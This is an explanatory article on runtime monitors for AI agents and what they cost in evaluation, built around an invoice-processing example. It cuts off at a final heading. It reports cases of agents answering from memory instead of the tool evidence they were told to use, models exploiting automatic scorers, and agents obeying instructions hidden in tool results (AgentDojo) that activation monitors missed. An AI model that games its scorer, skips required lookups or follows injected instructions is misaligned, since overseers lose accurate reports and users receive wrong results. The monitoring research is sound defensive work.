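# Runtime monitors for hidden faults in AI systems, and what they cost in evaluation

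## Hidden faults, runtime monitors and evaluability

A runtime monitor is a program that checks another program as it runs and raises an alarm when that program's behaviour breaks a stated expectation. Engineers have used monitors on telephone exchanges, mainframes and spacecraft for decades. They now also use them on AI systems, particularly agents, in which a language model chooses the steps of a task and carries them out through software tools, such as a database search or a bank transfer. Monitors are meant to catch defects that testing missed, but they are software too and can have defects of their own. Anyone judging whether the whole system is safe therefore has to judge the monitor as well.

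### Fault, error and failure

Suppose a company pays its suppliers thirty days after the invoice date and uses an AI agent to read the invoices and approve the payments. The suppliers write the day first, but the agent's date parser, the code that converts text such as "03/04/2026" into a date, puts the month first whenever that gives a real date. It reads 3 April as 4 March, so the company pays a month early, and 9 April as 4 September, so the company pays five months late. It reads 25 April correctly, because there is no 25th month and the parser then tries the other order. The agent doesn't crash or show an error message when it misreads a date.

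The widely used data-analysis library pandas has done this. *PDEP-4* (Gorelli, 2022), a proposal to change the library, gave the example of a column holding 12-01-2000 and 13-01-2000, which pandas read as 1 December and 13 January without a warning. The project adopted the proposal, and pandas now infers one format from the first row and applies it to the rest. This makes a column consistent but does little for an agent that parses invoices one at a time, because the format of each date is then inferred from that date alone. The pandas documentation also warns that the library's day-first setting "is not strict".

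The vocabulary for such cases comes from dependability engineering. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which a system's service deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. In the invoice system, the parser's preference for month-first dates is the fault, the wrong date in memory is the error, and the payment on the wrong day is the failure. A fault can lie dormant, as the parser's does on every invoice dated after the 12th of the month. An error can also exist without causing a failure. If a supplier's contract says "payment on receipt", for example, the wrong date doesn't affect the payment. In AI systems, a fault may lie in the training data, the trained model or the way the components fit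 together, as well as in the code.

A hidden fault is one that survived testing and gives no obvious sign when it acts. It can still occur often. The date parser gets 132 dates wrong, or 36% of a 365-day year. There are 144 dates with a day number of 12 or less, but 12 of those (1 January, 2 February and so on) read the same when day and month are swapped. A tester whose sample invoices all carry month-end dates will not find the fault, because those day numbers are all above 12.

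### Why testing leaves faults behind

Some faults appear only under unusual conditions. In March 2026, Anthropic shipped a change to its programming agent, Claude Code, that was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once from any session left idle for more than an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, and users complained that the agent had become forgetful and repetitive. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and the staff's own use of the product, but few tests leave a session idle for an hour. Users' reports prompted engineers to investigate, and they needed more than a week to confirm the cause.

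A small test can miss a rare fault even when the fault needs no special trigger. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) starts from the observation that evaluation sets are orders of magnitude smaller than deployment. If a system fails on one request in 10,000, a test of 1,000 requests has a chance of 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000, about 9.5%, of showing the failure at least once. The same system, serving 100,000 requests a day, will fail about ten times a day.

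Conditions also change after release. In August 2025 a routing error sent 0.8% of the requests for one of Anthropic's models to servers configured for much longer texts. After engineers made a routine change to load balancing on 29 August, the same fault affected 16% of requests in the worst hour of 31 August. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* concedes that its evaluations did not capture the degradation users were reporting, partly because the model often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The invoice company could see a similar rise in errors if it took on a single supplier that bills on the first of the month, because eleven of that supplier's twelve invoices a year would come out wrong.

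Stankovic and Strigini (2009), in *A survey on online monitoring approaches of computer-based systems*, noted that automatic failure reporting concentrates on crashes, which are easy to detect, and ignores wrong results, which can matter just as much. Agents are badly exposed to wrong results because they take so many of their facts from APIs, the interfaces through which one program queries another. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, sent requests containing plausible mistakes, such as a misnamed filter, to 15 public research APIs. Eleven of them returned a success code with a wrong or incomplete result for at least one such request, including one count that was 691 times too large.

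Agents that write software also fail silently. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 recorded runs from seven agent frameworks, focusing on code that passes its unit tests but neglects security. It confirmed 170 silent failures, about one run in six. The tasks came from security-focused datasets, so this proportion probably does not apply to ordinary work.

The last difficulty is that many AI outputs have no recorded right answer. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) defines a test oracle as the part of a test that decides whether the result is correct. A person can check an invoice date by reading the invoice. But the agent's email telling a supplier why it has refused an invoice could be worded in many acceptable ways, and some versions that look fine would be subtly wrong. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) attributes the difficulty to four properties of language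 models: their outputs are open-ended, one input has several valid responses, the response depends heavily on context, and the same input can produce different outputs. Human labellers may then disagree about what "correct" means. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, add that a test may pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the system, which leaves the developer unsure whether there is a fault.

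### What a monitor consists of

A monitor needs something to observe, an expectation to compare it with, a verdict and a response. In the invoice system, it could observe the date the parser produced and the day the invoice arrived. The expectation is that no invoice is dated after the day it arrives. The verdict is pass or fail for each invoice, and the response to a fail is to hold the payment and send the invoice to a clerk.

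This monitor would catch about half of the swapped dates. When the day number is larger than the month number, the swap moves the date forward by almost four weeks or more, so an invoice that arrives promptly appears to be dated in the future. The monitor therefore stops the invoice of 9 April. The invoice of 3 April turns into one of 4 March, which looks like any invoice that spent a few weeks in the post, so the monitor doesn't report it. An unreported failure like this is called a miss. The company could catch the remaining swaps by adding a second expectation, that no invoice is more than three weeks old, but this would also hold up every genuine invoice that a supplier sent late. Those reports would be false alarms, because nothing is wrong with the invoices.

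Researchers use stricter terms for the same parts. In *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues call each observation an event and the sequence of events from one run a trace. A specification describes which traces are acceptable. For example, a traffic light must never show yellow directly after red. This rule is precise enough for a program to generate the monitor from it. Some specification languages allow a third verdict, "undecided", when later events could still decide it either way.

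The response can matter more than the detection. Dip and colleagues built a monitor for agents that ask an API how many records meet certain conditions. After each answer the monitor sends two further queries and tests an identity:

N(F and C) + N(F and not C) = N(F)

N is the count that the API returns, C is the last condition and F is all the others. If the API ignores C in a catalogue of 400 records and there are no other conditions, all three counts come back as 400, and the sum fails. The monitor releases results that pass and re-checks those that fail. If a result fails again, the monitor withholds the number. If the expectation is only a pattern learned from earlier responses, it may be wrong, so the monitor attaches a warning instead of withholding the number.

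With faults planted in the API and no monitor, seven openly available models gave wrong counts in 74.0% of runs. This fell to 70.1% when the monitor only warned the agent, and to 1.7% when it withheld the number. Of the wrong answers given after a warning, 40% mentioned the warning but reported the number anyway. The 1.7% applies to the kinds of fault that Dip and colleagues designed their monitor to catch. On new kinds, withholding the number cut wrong answers from 61.1% to 24.5%. The gain comes mostly from agents saying that the count cannot be determined, so users get fewer wrong answers but not many more right ones.

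Unlike a test before release, which runs the system on chosen inputs, often with the right answers at hand, a monitor has to deal with whatever arrives, one run at a time and usually without the right answer. Bartocci and colleagues describe monitoring as accepting limited coverage in return for very precise information about the run that took place. An audit comes later still. An accountant who compares 200 of last year's payments with the paper invoices can discover the date fault and estimate how many payments it affected, but only after the money has gone out.

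### From runtime verification to monitoring AI

People monitored computers for faults long before there was a theory of how to do it. In the early days of computing, technicians inspected vacuum tubes by eye, and by the 1970s and 1980s, as Stankovic and Strigini recount, manufacturers such as IBM and DEC were diagnosing customers' machines over telephone lines. Runtime verification became a research field under that name with a workshop in 2001, which grew into an annual conference in 2010. A competition between tools followed in 2014. The field's founders wanted a lighter companion to model checking and theorem proving, which try to establish a property for every possible run of a program. Checking a single run takes far less work, but it requires an exact description of what the run should look like.

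AI systems make that proviso hard to meet. A researcher in 2001 could have written the monitor for invoice dates, but could hardly have written one that checks whether the email to the supplier is accurate and fair. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the infrastructure that serves language models, observes that engineers have decades of conventions for monitoring distributed systems but no established convention for monitoring whether the content passing through a language-model pipeline still makes sense.

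The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) came to a similar view in March 2026, after three workshops and a review of 87 papers. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) give three reasons to monitor after deployment: to confirm that a system works reliably in real conditions, to track unforeseen outputs and drift (a gradual change in the inputs or in performance), and to discover unexpected consequences of using AI in new settings. They sort the work into six categories, from basic functioning to effects on society. They also call the field's best practices, validated methods and common terminology "nascent". Workshop participants complained of missing standards and of too little data with known right answers, and they did not know how to tell when a model was out of date. One asked how monitoring differed from an audit.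 Some of these problems may persist because the field has overlooked research outside AI, where Rao and colleagues allow that useful methods may exist. Runtime verification seems an obvious place to start, at least for the parts of an AI system that have a definite right answer.

### Evaluability

Evaluability is how easily and reliably an assessor can establish what a system does and how often it fails. A monitor can help, because an assessor can compare its log with the total number of invoices processed to estimate how often the system fails in real use, which no set of test invoices can show. But the estimate depends on the monitor's accuracy, so the assessor also needs to know how many failures it misses, how often it raises a false alarm and whether it is running. A monitor that withholds results also changes what the system does, so test results from before its installation no longer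 describe the system in use.

A monitor can stop working without anyone noticing, so checking that it runs is more than a formality. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines a personal-assistant agent with 4,286 unit tests and 827 automated checks on its configuration and behaviour. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something had failed while every automated indicator stayed green. The failures lasted from 13 hours to 60 days, and a person reading the agent's output noticed about 70% of them. One watchdog script had been dead for seven days, and 67 of the 827 checks had for months been executing an empty line of code, which always passes. Wu studied only one system, which he built and runs, so the 70% may not hold elsewhere. The empty checks are harder to dismiss. Wu found them only when he deliberately broke a rule to test a new check and got no alarm. Until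 then, an assessor reading the audit results would have counted those 67 passes as evidence that the system was sound.

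## Choosing what to watch and writing the check

Wu's empty checks could never fail because they stated no expectation. To write a useful check, the builder starts with a harmful failure, such as the invoice agent paying the wrong bank account, and then looks for an observable sign of it. Here the sign is an account number in the payment request that differs from the one in the company's supplier records, so the expectation is that the two numbers match. The best place to check is the payment request, just before it goes to the bank, because comparing the numbers when the agent first reads the invoice would miss any change the agent makes afterwards.

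Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe named the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data are easy to get, as a major obstacle to monitoring. A team falls into this habit when it works in the opposite order and starts with whatever the system already records. For an AI agent, the easy data are response times and status codes, the short numbers a server returns to indicate success or an error.

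Users' complaints are a better source of signs to watch for. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), a follow-up to Wu's study, lists some of the problems a person noticed in the agent's output. The previous day's analysis had never arrived, a section on signals did not match the section on actions, and a digest "looked shallow". A program can easily check that an analysis arrives every day and, with more work, that two sections agree. Defining "shallow" is much harder. The system's automated checks had missed such failures because the checks read status codes and the failures were in the content.

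People have to tell a monitor what counts as wrong. Onnes (2022), in *Monitoring AI systems*, calls these expectations "prescriptions". For example, a model trained on several hospitals' records may recommend a treatment that is reasonable in general but breaks the protocol of the hospital using it. Onnes argues that learning prescriptions from data would not help, because the result would be another model much like the AI system itself. Anomaly detectors do learn normal behaviour from data, but they report unusual cases, and an unusual invoice may be correct. A prescription must also specify who has to follow it and when. Before a company can check that "large payments need approval", it must define what amount is large, who may approve the payment and whether the rule covers refunds.

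Rao and colleagues drew up six categories of monitoring, which can suggest failures to list. The table gives one possible check on the invoice agent for each category.

| Category | NIST's question, shortened | A check on the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | On 50 invoices a week that a clerk also reads, the agent's dates and amounts agree with the clerk's |
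| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Every invoice leaves the queue within a day of arriving |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent and of high quality? | Every refusal email gives a reason and names the invoice line it concerns |
| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Payments go only to accounts already in the supplier records |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to regulations and directives? | No invoice disappears from the archive before the legal retention period ends |
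| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Small suppliers do not wait longer for their money, on average, than large ones |

The categories overlap. The check on accounts, for instance, would stop an honest misreading as well as a fraud. They also present different difficulties. On functionality, practitioners mostly wanted to know how to measure it, whereas on compliance they were unsure what to look for. Large-scale impacts may not show up in any single case. If a small supplier is paid five days late, nobody files an incident report, even if a thousand others are also paid late.

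### One run, many runs and the joins between components

Some checks need only the record of one run, which here means the agent's handling of one invoice. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) describe a language for writing rules about an agent's tool calls. One of their rules requires every name, file path and number in the agent's answer to appear in something a tool returned during the run. They asked three models where to find particular functions and classes in 16 public code repositories. With an ordinary prompt, the two larger models answered correctly about half the time, but almost none of those answers passed the rule. The models had probably answered from memory. Across all three models, the share of correct answers fell from 52% for the most popular repositories to 24% for the least popular, which the models are less likely to have seen in training. Checking only whether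 the answers were correct would not have shown that the agents were skipping the lookup.

For the invoice agent, the same rule would require the account number and amount in a payment to appear on the invoice or in the supplier's record. But an answer that contains no names or numbers passes automatically. When Elkoussy and Perez told the models to answer only from evidence, more answers from the larger models passed, and most of the extra passes were refusals. Whoever uses such a rule should also count how many answers contained a name or number to check.

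Other failures become obvious only when several runs are compared. For example, the supplier that bills on the first of every month sends invoices dated 1 February, 1 March and 1 April, which the agent's parser reads as 2 January, 3 January and 4 January. All these dates fall before the invoices arrive, so they pass the check for future dates. But the invoices should be about a month apart, and the parsed dates are one day apart. A monitor that stores the date of each supplier's previous invoice would catch the fault in February.

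Checks across runs often need different tools. For example, the company might expect the monitor to hold no more than 2% of payments in any 30 days. The survey *SoK* (2026) notes that basic past-time temporal logic, a notation for rules about what has happened so far, cannot add up numbers. A rule about a rate therefore needs a richer notation or a language built for numerical streams. Elkoussy and Perez's language also cannot express rules that compare separate runs, such as a rule that the agent must read the same invoice the same way twice. For a small system, an ordinary database query is enough to check both kinds of rule.

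The connections between components need checks too, because something can get lost between components that all work. *FailureAtlas* gives the example of a proxy that relays messages to a language model and drops one of the user's messages. The model makes up an answer without it, and the server returns a well-formed response on time, with a success status code. Counting the messages on both sides of the proxy would reveal the loss. The invoice company could run a similar check every evening, confirming that the number of invoices that arrived that day, plus those left over from the day before, equals the number paid, refused, held or still waiting.

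Such comparisons are harder in large systems. Rao and colleagues report that each part may keep its own log, and that communication delays make it impossible to record every part's state at the same instant. Counting in the evening, when few invoices are moving, avoids most of this problem.

### Turning a written rule into a monitor

The monitor for a rule such as "no payment without prior approval" can be a small state machine. This is a program that is always in one of a few states and changes state when certain events occur.

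The machine starts each invoice in the state "waiting", with the verdict "not yet known". If an approval arrives while the invoice is waiting, the invoice moves to "approved" and the verdict becomes true. If a payment arrives first, the invoice moves to "violated" and the verdict becomes false. An invoice never leaves "approved" or "violated", and all other events leave its state unchanged. The table shows how the machine handles a good trace and a bad one.

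| Step | Good trace | Verdict | Bad trace | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent reads invoice | Not yet known | Agent reads invoice | Not yet known |
| 2 | Agent looks up supplier | Not yet known | Agent sends payment | False |
| 3 | Manager approves | True | Manager approves | False |
| 4 | Agent sends payment | True | | |

The good trace gets the verdict "true" at the approval, before any money moves, because nothing later can break the rule. In the bad trace, the late approval does not change the verdict. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) gives a formula of the same form, "not p until init", for a program that must not do something before it initialises itself.

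The machine applies the rule literally, so the builder has to look for what the rule leaves out. Each invoice needs its own machine, because if a single machine tracked all the invoices, one approval would cover every later payment. Similarly, a rule that every opened file must be closed has to match each file with its own closing. An approval for €500 should not cover a payment of €5,000 either. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) propose tying each approval to the exact payee and amount. They also show rules with time limits, under which a consent given 12 hours ago is valid and one given 48 hours ago has expired.

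The machine in the table would also let the agent pay the same approved invoice twice. To prevent this, each payment has to return the machine to "waiting", so that a second payment without a second approval breaks the rule. The final verdict can then never be "true", because another payment might always follow.

Even a correct machine can't check for approvals if the log doesn't record them. Kekatos and colleagues ran five rules of this kind over recorded agent runs from AgentDojo, a public collection of tests for agent security. None of the 6,899 runs, all by OpenAI's GPT-4o, contained an approval. Each run has only one user message, at the start, so the user never had a chance to approve anything. The approval rule for payments therefore in effect prohibited all payments. Together, the five rules flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%), and 79.2% of those in the banking tasks.

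In another collection, τ-bench, the agents' instructions require them to ask the user before changing anything, and 1,039 of 1,980 runs contained an approval before the change. The users gave their approval in conversation, and none of the 26 tools in τ-bench is an approval tool, so a monitor that read only the tool calls would have missed every approval. Kekatos and colleagues recommend recording twelve fields for every event, including the time, the recipient, an approval number and the state of the system before and after.

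Someone must also decide which recorded events count as an approval. Kekatos and colleagues first searched for parts of words, and "ack", one of their signs of approval, also matched unrelated tools for the chat program Slack. A false match like this can keep a monitor from raising an alarm, because an irrelevant event is counted as permission. *MENTOR* (2026) uses a language model for this step. The system turns a written procedure into rules about the order of tool calls and the values they may contain, and the model then translates the task and some of the tools' results into events that the rules can use. This suits procedures written in ordinary language, but the rules become unreliable if the model labels events incorrectly.

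### True, false and not yet known

Under Leucker and Schallhart's definition, a verdict is false only if no continuation of the trace could satisfy the rule, true only if every continuation would, and inconclusive otherwise. They argue that allowing only true and false would be misleading. Suppose the rule is "never pay a blocked supplier" and the agent has made a thousand payments without breaking it. Calling the rule true would be premature, because the next payment might go to a blocked supplier. The verdict stays inconclusive for as long as the agent runs, unless it pays a blocked supplier, which would make the verdict false.

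"Eventually X" is the reverse. Under the rule "the supplier eventually receives a reply", a log with no reply can always be extended by one more event, the reply, and the longer trace would satisfy the rule. The verdict can therefore never be false, and the monitor will not report a violation however long the supplier has waited.

"Every query eventually receives a reply" is even harder to monitor, because no finite trace can confirm or refute it. An open query may still get a reply, and a later query may never get one. Leucker and Schallhart handle such rules by splitting "inconclusive" into "presumably true", when no query is open, and "presumably false", when one is. A clerk can use these verdicts to see that a reply is outstanding, but not to judge when the delay is worrying.

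A deadline solves this. "Every query receives a reply within ten working days" becomes false as soon as the tenth day ends without one. The monitor needs a clock, because a missing reply produces no event to react to. If the run has a definite end, the builder can use that as the deadline. Elkoussy and Perez check their "eventually" rules after the agent has finished. *MENTOR* enforces such rules earlier, by blocking the agent's call to declare its task done until it has met all its obligations.

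### When a failure is visible

A set of checks can be correct one by one and still leave a failure invisible. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, gives a condition for this. Let s be the state of a failing system and M the set of measures in use, M₁ to Mₙ. Each measure has an accepted range, meaning the values it takes when the system is working. Then

δ(s, M) = 1 if at least one Mᵢ(s) lies outside its accepted range, and 0 otherwise.

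The failure is visible if δ is 1. Suppose the company measures the agent's response time, its error rate and the number of invoices with future dates. When the parser reads 1 March as 3 January, all three measurements stay in range and δ is 0. If the company also measures the interval between a supplier's invoices, δ becomes 1, provided the accepted range is narrow enough. A range of 0 to 60 days would make the failure invisible again. A δ of 1 is only a minimum requirement, because it doesn't rule out false alarms or ensure that anyone reads the report.

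Bajaj calls the blindness "incidental" if an available check would have revealed the failure but nobody had deployed it. The remedy is to add that check. The blindness is "structural" if no available signal could have revealed the failure, and detecting it then requires a new kind of evidence, such as people's ratings of the output.

In most of the cases that Bajaj describes, people outside the system discovered the failure. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer filed a brief citing six cases that ChatGPT had invented. The citations looked real, and the invention was discovered when the airline's lawyers could not find the cases. Air Canada's chatbot told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip. No component compared the chatbot's answers with the airline's policy, and the mistake was discovered when the passenger claimed the money. The British Post Office's Horizon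 system, which was accounting software and not AI, produced false discrepancies in branch accounts from 1999 onwards. Auditors treated the system's own figures as correct, and more than 700 sub-postmasters were wrongfully prosecuted. The full extent of the faults became known only after sub-postmasters sued.

Users found other failures. In March 2023, developers noticed that GPT-4 was following instructions differently and writing code in a different style, although OpenAI had announced no update. Their forum posts revealed the change about a week after it began. Users of Microsoft's Bing Chat got it to disclose its hidden instructions and drop its intended persona, and no part of the system checked its replies against those instructions. In a composite case drawn from several companies, an AI system's answers grew longer, and its operators noticed three weeks later while reviewing old support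 tickets. By contrast, a server that runs out of graphics memory returns errors within seconds.

Bajaj applies the condition to training as well. TRL, a popular library for training language models, used the wrong ratio in a correction term of one algorithm. The usual training curves looked healthy, and a contributor found the fault by comparing the code with a published specification. Bajaj classes this as structural blindness, but also lists auditing the ratio as a way to detect the fault. A team could have run that audit during training, so the line between structural and incidental blindness depends on how hard one looks for measures.

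The other training cases are known patterns rather than single incidents, and the standard training measures look good in all of them. Human ratings can reveal a model that has learned to exploit its automatic scorer, fresh test questions can reveal one that saw the old questions in training, and a measure of variety can reveal one whose answers have become too similar.

Of 36 public incidents that Bajaj collected, 19 (53%) were silent, meaning that no alert fired and people found out through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. None of the four infrastructure failures was silent, but all five evaluation failures were. The median time to detection was 2 hours for infrastructure and 720 hours (30 days) for evaluation. Bajaj decided which incidents were silent. A second engineer agreed with Bajaj on all 20 incidents in a sample, but checked only the type of failure, not whether it was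 silent. The incidents also come from courts, regulators, company reports and the press, which seldom cover failures that an alarm caught early. The 53% is therefore a poor guide to failures in general. The contrast between infrastructure and evaluation rests on only nine incidents, but it is more believable because a flawed evaluation, unlike a server failure, produces no obvious error.

### Gaps that a check inherits

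The main limit on all these checks is that the people who write them often work from the same requirements as the people who build the system. Suppose the invoice company's requirements never mention credit notes, which suppliers issue to reduce what a customer owes. The agent treats a credit note for €800 as an invoice and pays €800. A manager has approved the payment from the agent's summary, the account number matches, the date is in order and the evening count balances. Every check passes because nobody who wrote the checks had thought of credit notes. Elkoussy and Perez warn of this problem in their own work, where an agent that follows a bad procedure perfectly gets a perfect score.

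Old evidence from software engineering suggests that missing cases are common among the faults that survive testing. For *Persistent Software Errors*, Glass (1981) read 200 problem reports, 100 from each of two software projects for military aircraft. The larger project had 150 programmers at its peak and about 500,000 instructions, and the smaller had 30 programmers and about 100,000 instructions. Both programs were already in service, and Glass chose the most recent errors, assuming they had escaped earlier checks. The most common kind was omitted logic, meaning that necessary code was missing, which accounted for 60 of the 200 errors (36 in the larger project and 24 in the smaller). Next came failure to reset data (23), errors introduced while correcting other errors (17) and documentation mistakes (16). Glass allowed an error to count in more than one category, and noted that a failure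 to reset data is almost always a case of omitted logic too.

A monitor might have caught some of the 60 errors of omitted logic, because the requirements may well have described the case that the programmer left out, and a check written from them could then have detected the error. Glass counted only 11 errors under inadequate requirements, 10 of them in the larger project. That figure may be too low, because a programmer who adds a missing condition may not report that the specification lacked it too. Glass also sorted the reports alone, and the faults of a language-model agent may be distributed quite differently from those of 1970s aircraft software. Still, the data suggest that checking a system against its written requirements is worthwhile, and that some faults will get through because the requirements omit the same case as the program.

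Having someone else write the checks helps if that person knows different things. A clerk who has handled invoices for years would probably ask about credit notes. Elkoussy and Perez likewise expect specialists in the field to write the rules, and acknowledge that this is a drawback. Another remedy is to compare the system's results with a record somebody else produced, as the contributor to TRL did with the published specification. Many suppliers send a monthly statement of what they think the customer owes. After the mistaken payment, the supplier's statement would show the company €1,600 better off than its own books do: €800 for the credit note and €800 for the money it should not have sent. The company could find that difference even if nobody had thought of credit notes beforehand.

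## Detecting faults in machine-learning components

After paying the €800 credit note, the invoice company might train a small model to sort incoming documents into invoices and credit notes. Nobody can write an exact check for this sorter, because suppliers lay out credit notes in hundreds of ways and some never use the words "credit note". If a rule could tell the two apart, the company would use it instead of a model.

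A monitor for the sorter has to use indirect signs instead. In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (2025), Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues call these signs surrogates, which are measurements that tend to change when a model becomes less accurate and that a program can take without knowing the right answer. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), of the consultancy Adelard, wrote a set of templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, to be used in arguing that an autonomous system is safe. In them, they distinguish environment, health and behaviour monitors. Their main example is a camera on a self-driving vehicle, but the distinction also fits the document sorter.

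| Monitor | What it observes | A failure it can catch | A failure it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | The model's inputs | The sorter mislabels a scan that is almost black | The sorter mislabels a clear scan of an ordinary credit note |
| Health | The model's internal state | The sorter wavers between the labels and picks the wrong one | The sorter gives the wrong label firmly |
| Behaviour | Inputs and outputs, against stated bounds | The sorter labels a document with a negative total as an invoice | The sorter mislabels a credit note whose total has no minus sign |

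### Checking the inputs

Models often fail on inputs unlike those in their training data. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues cite a trial in which systems for finding polyps in medical images found significantly fewer after a change of hospital or lighting. An environment monitor checks for such changes. Some are large enough for a simple sensor to detect. For example, a photocell can detect when the light is too poor for a drone's camera.

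*Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) describes a monitor for a Renault factory, where a model inspects photographs of welds on rear axles. The developers judged that brightness and blur affected the model's accuracy most. They ran the model on altered images to find the range in which it worked well, and the monitor raises an alarm when an image falls outside that range. LNE, a French testing laboratory, then tried the monitor on 11,000 images. The monitor flagged between 90% and 100% of the badly degraded images, depending on the type of alteration, but it also raised many false alarms.

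The trial measured whether the monitor detected poor images, not whether the model misclassified the weld. A model may classify a blurred photograph correctly and misclassify a sharp photograph of an unusual crack, so the 90% to 100% result does not show how many wrong verdicts the monitor would miss.

A new supplier's credit note can be bright and sharp yet unlike anything in the training data. A common way to detect this is to turn each document into a list of numbers and measure its distance from the nearest training document. A larger distance means a more unusual document, and someone has to decide how large it must be to trigger an alarm.

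### Setting the threshold

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that can set this threshold from examples. The company sets aside 99 normal documents that it did not use in training and computes their scores. To limit false alarms to 10% of normal documents, it takes the 90th smallest score, say 0.62, as the threshold. Any new document that scores above 0.62 raises an alarm.

The 10% comes from counting. Adding the new document's score to the other 99 makes 100 scores. If the new document comes from the same source as the calibration documents, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of places 91 to 100, and the chance of that is 10 in 100. In general, for n calibration scores and a false-alarm limit α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

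k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

This works for any score, but only while new cases resemble the calibration cases. If the company calibrates in June and takes on 40 foreign suppliers in September, far more than 10% of harmless documents could raise an alarm.

The method also doesn't guarantee a limit on misses, because its calculation used no mislabelled credit notes. A monitor that gave every document a random score would meet the 10% guarantee on false alarms but report only 10% of the mislabelled credit notes.

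The 10% is an average over all the calibration sets the company might have drawn. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives a formula for how much the rate can vary. With 99 documents, about one calibration set in twenty gives a threshold whose true false-alarm rate is above 15%. A company that wants to be 95% confident of staying within 10% has to set its threshold at the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th, and will miss more failures. For a 5% limit at the same confidence, it needs at least 59 independent normal cases. With fewer, even a threshold at the highest score has more than a 5% chance of exceeding the limit.

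Repeated checks further raise the chance of a false alarm. If a monitor has a 5% false-alarm rate per check and makes ten independent checks on each task, the chance of at least one false alarm on a faultless task is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. With twenty checks it is 64%. The rate per task matters to a clerk who has to reopen the whole task after any alarm. The company can control that rate by taking the highest score in each task as the task's score and calibrating the monitor on these task scores.

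Bloomfield and colleagues describe a fuller form of conformal prediction, which returns every label that would not make the document look too unusual. If the sorter returns both labels, either could be right, and if it returns neither, the document is unlike any in the reference collection. Bloomfield and colleagues also warn that if new documents are added to the collection, those with the same strange layout will resemble one another, so the later ones may no longer look unusual.

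### Checking the model's own state

A health monitor checks for signs that the model is working poorly, such as unusual internal activity or an answer that changes easily. Bloomfield and colleagues describe one method, attribution-based confidence, which changes the features that most influenced the answer and counts how often the answer stays the same.

Suppose the sorter awards points to each label. In one document it finds the word "credit", a negative total and the number of an earlier invoice. These earn "credit note" 6, 3 and 1 points, or 10 in all. The document also has a due date, which earns "invoice" 5 points, so the sorter chooses "credit note". The monitor then takes five steps:

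1. It chooses a baseline, here an empty document that earns no points for either label.
2. It works out how much each feature contributed to the winning score: 6, 3 and 1. (For a neural network, this takes a separate attribution method.)
3. It divides each contribution by the total, which gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. (If features have values other than 0 and 1, it first divides each contribution by the feature's value.)
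4. It makes many copies of the document, and in each copy it deletes each feature with that feature's probability.
5. It runs the sorter on the copies. The confidence is the share of copies that still get the label "credit note".

A copy keeps its label only if it still contains the word "credit", because the other two features are worth 4 points together and the due date is worth 5. The word remains in 40% of copies, so the confidence is 40%. A second document has features worth 4, 3 and 3 points. Its total is also 10, but any two of these features outweigh the due date, so it keeps its label in about 74% of copies. The sorter gives both documents the same scores, even though the first label depends on a single word.

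The method treats the model as a black box, so it works with many kinds of model and needs no recalibration when the model changes. However, it requires one run of the model per copy, which may be too slow for a vehicle. The larger limitation is that a stable answer can be wrong. If the training data labelled all of one supplier's credit notes as invoices, the sorter will repeat the mistake with high confidence. An unfamiliar document can also produce a stable answer, so Bloomfield and colleagues would use the method only alongside an environment monitor.

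Developers can also train a model to report a confidence c, between 0 and 1, with each answer. During training, the program replaces the model's answer P with a blend of P and the true answer T:

cP + (1 − c)T

A low c moves the blend towards the truth and reduces the penalty for a mistake. A second penalty discourages low values of c, as otherwise the model could always output zero. In experiments, c tended to be low on unfamiliar inputs, so it can serve as an environment monitor. Although c looks like a probability, it is not one, because changing the strength of the second penalty rescales it. Developers must find a suitable threshold by testing.

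For language models, researchers often train a small classifier on the activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text. Since these come from the input, a good enough analysis of the same input could in principle find any information they contain. Using the activations is more practical because the model has already processed the input and the extra classifier takes little compute.

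Gao tested such classifiers as alarms. The usual measure of quality is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Monitors that combined activations with the visible text reached 0.957 for recognising high-stakes requests and 0.935 for predicting refusals. At thresholds set for 5% false alarms, they detected 64% of the high-stakes requests and 72% of the refusals.

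The gap was much wider on AgentDojo, where the task was to predict whether an agent would obey an instruction hidden in a tool's result. An activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 but detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once in ten attempts. Gao had planned for at least 40 such cases and so treats the test as too small for a firm claim. Still, a monitor that caught even a fifth of them would be very unlikely to miss all 38. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, most of which would cause far more false alarms than an operator could accept. With thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms, the main monitors produced about 19% to 20%.

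### Checking outputs, now and over time

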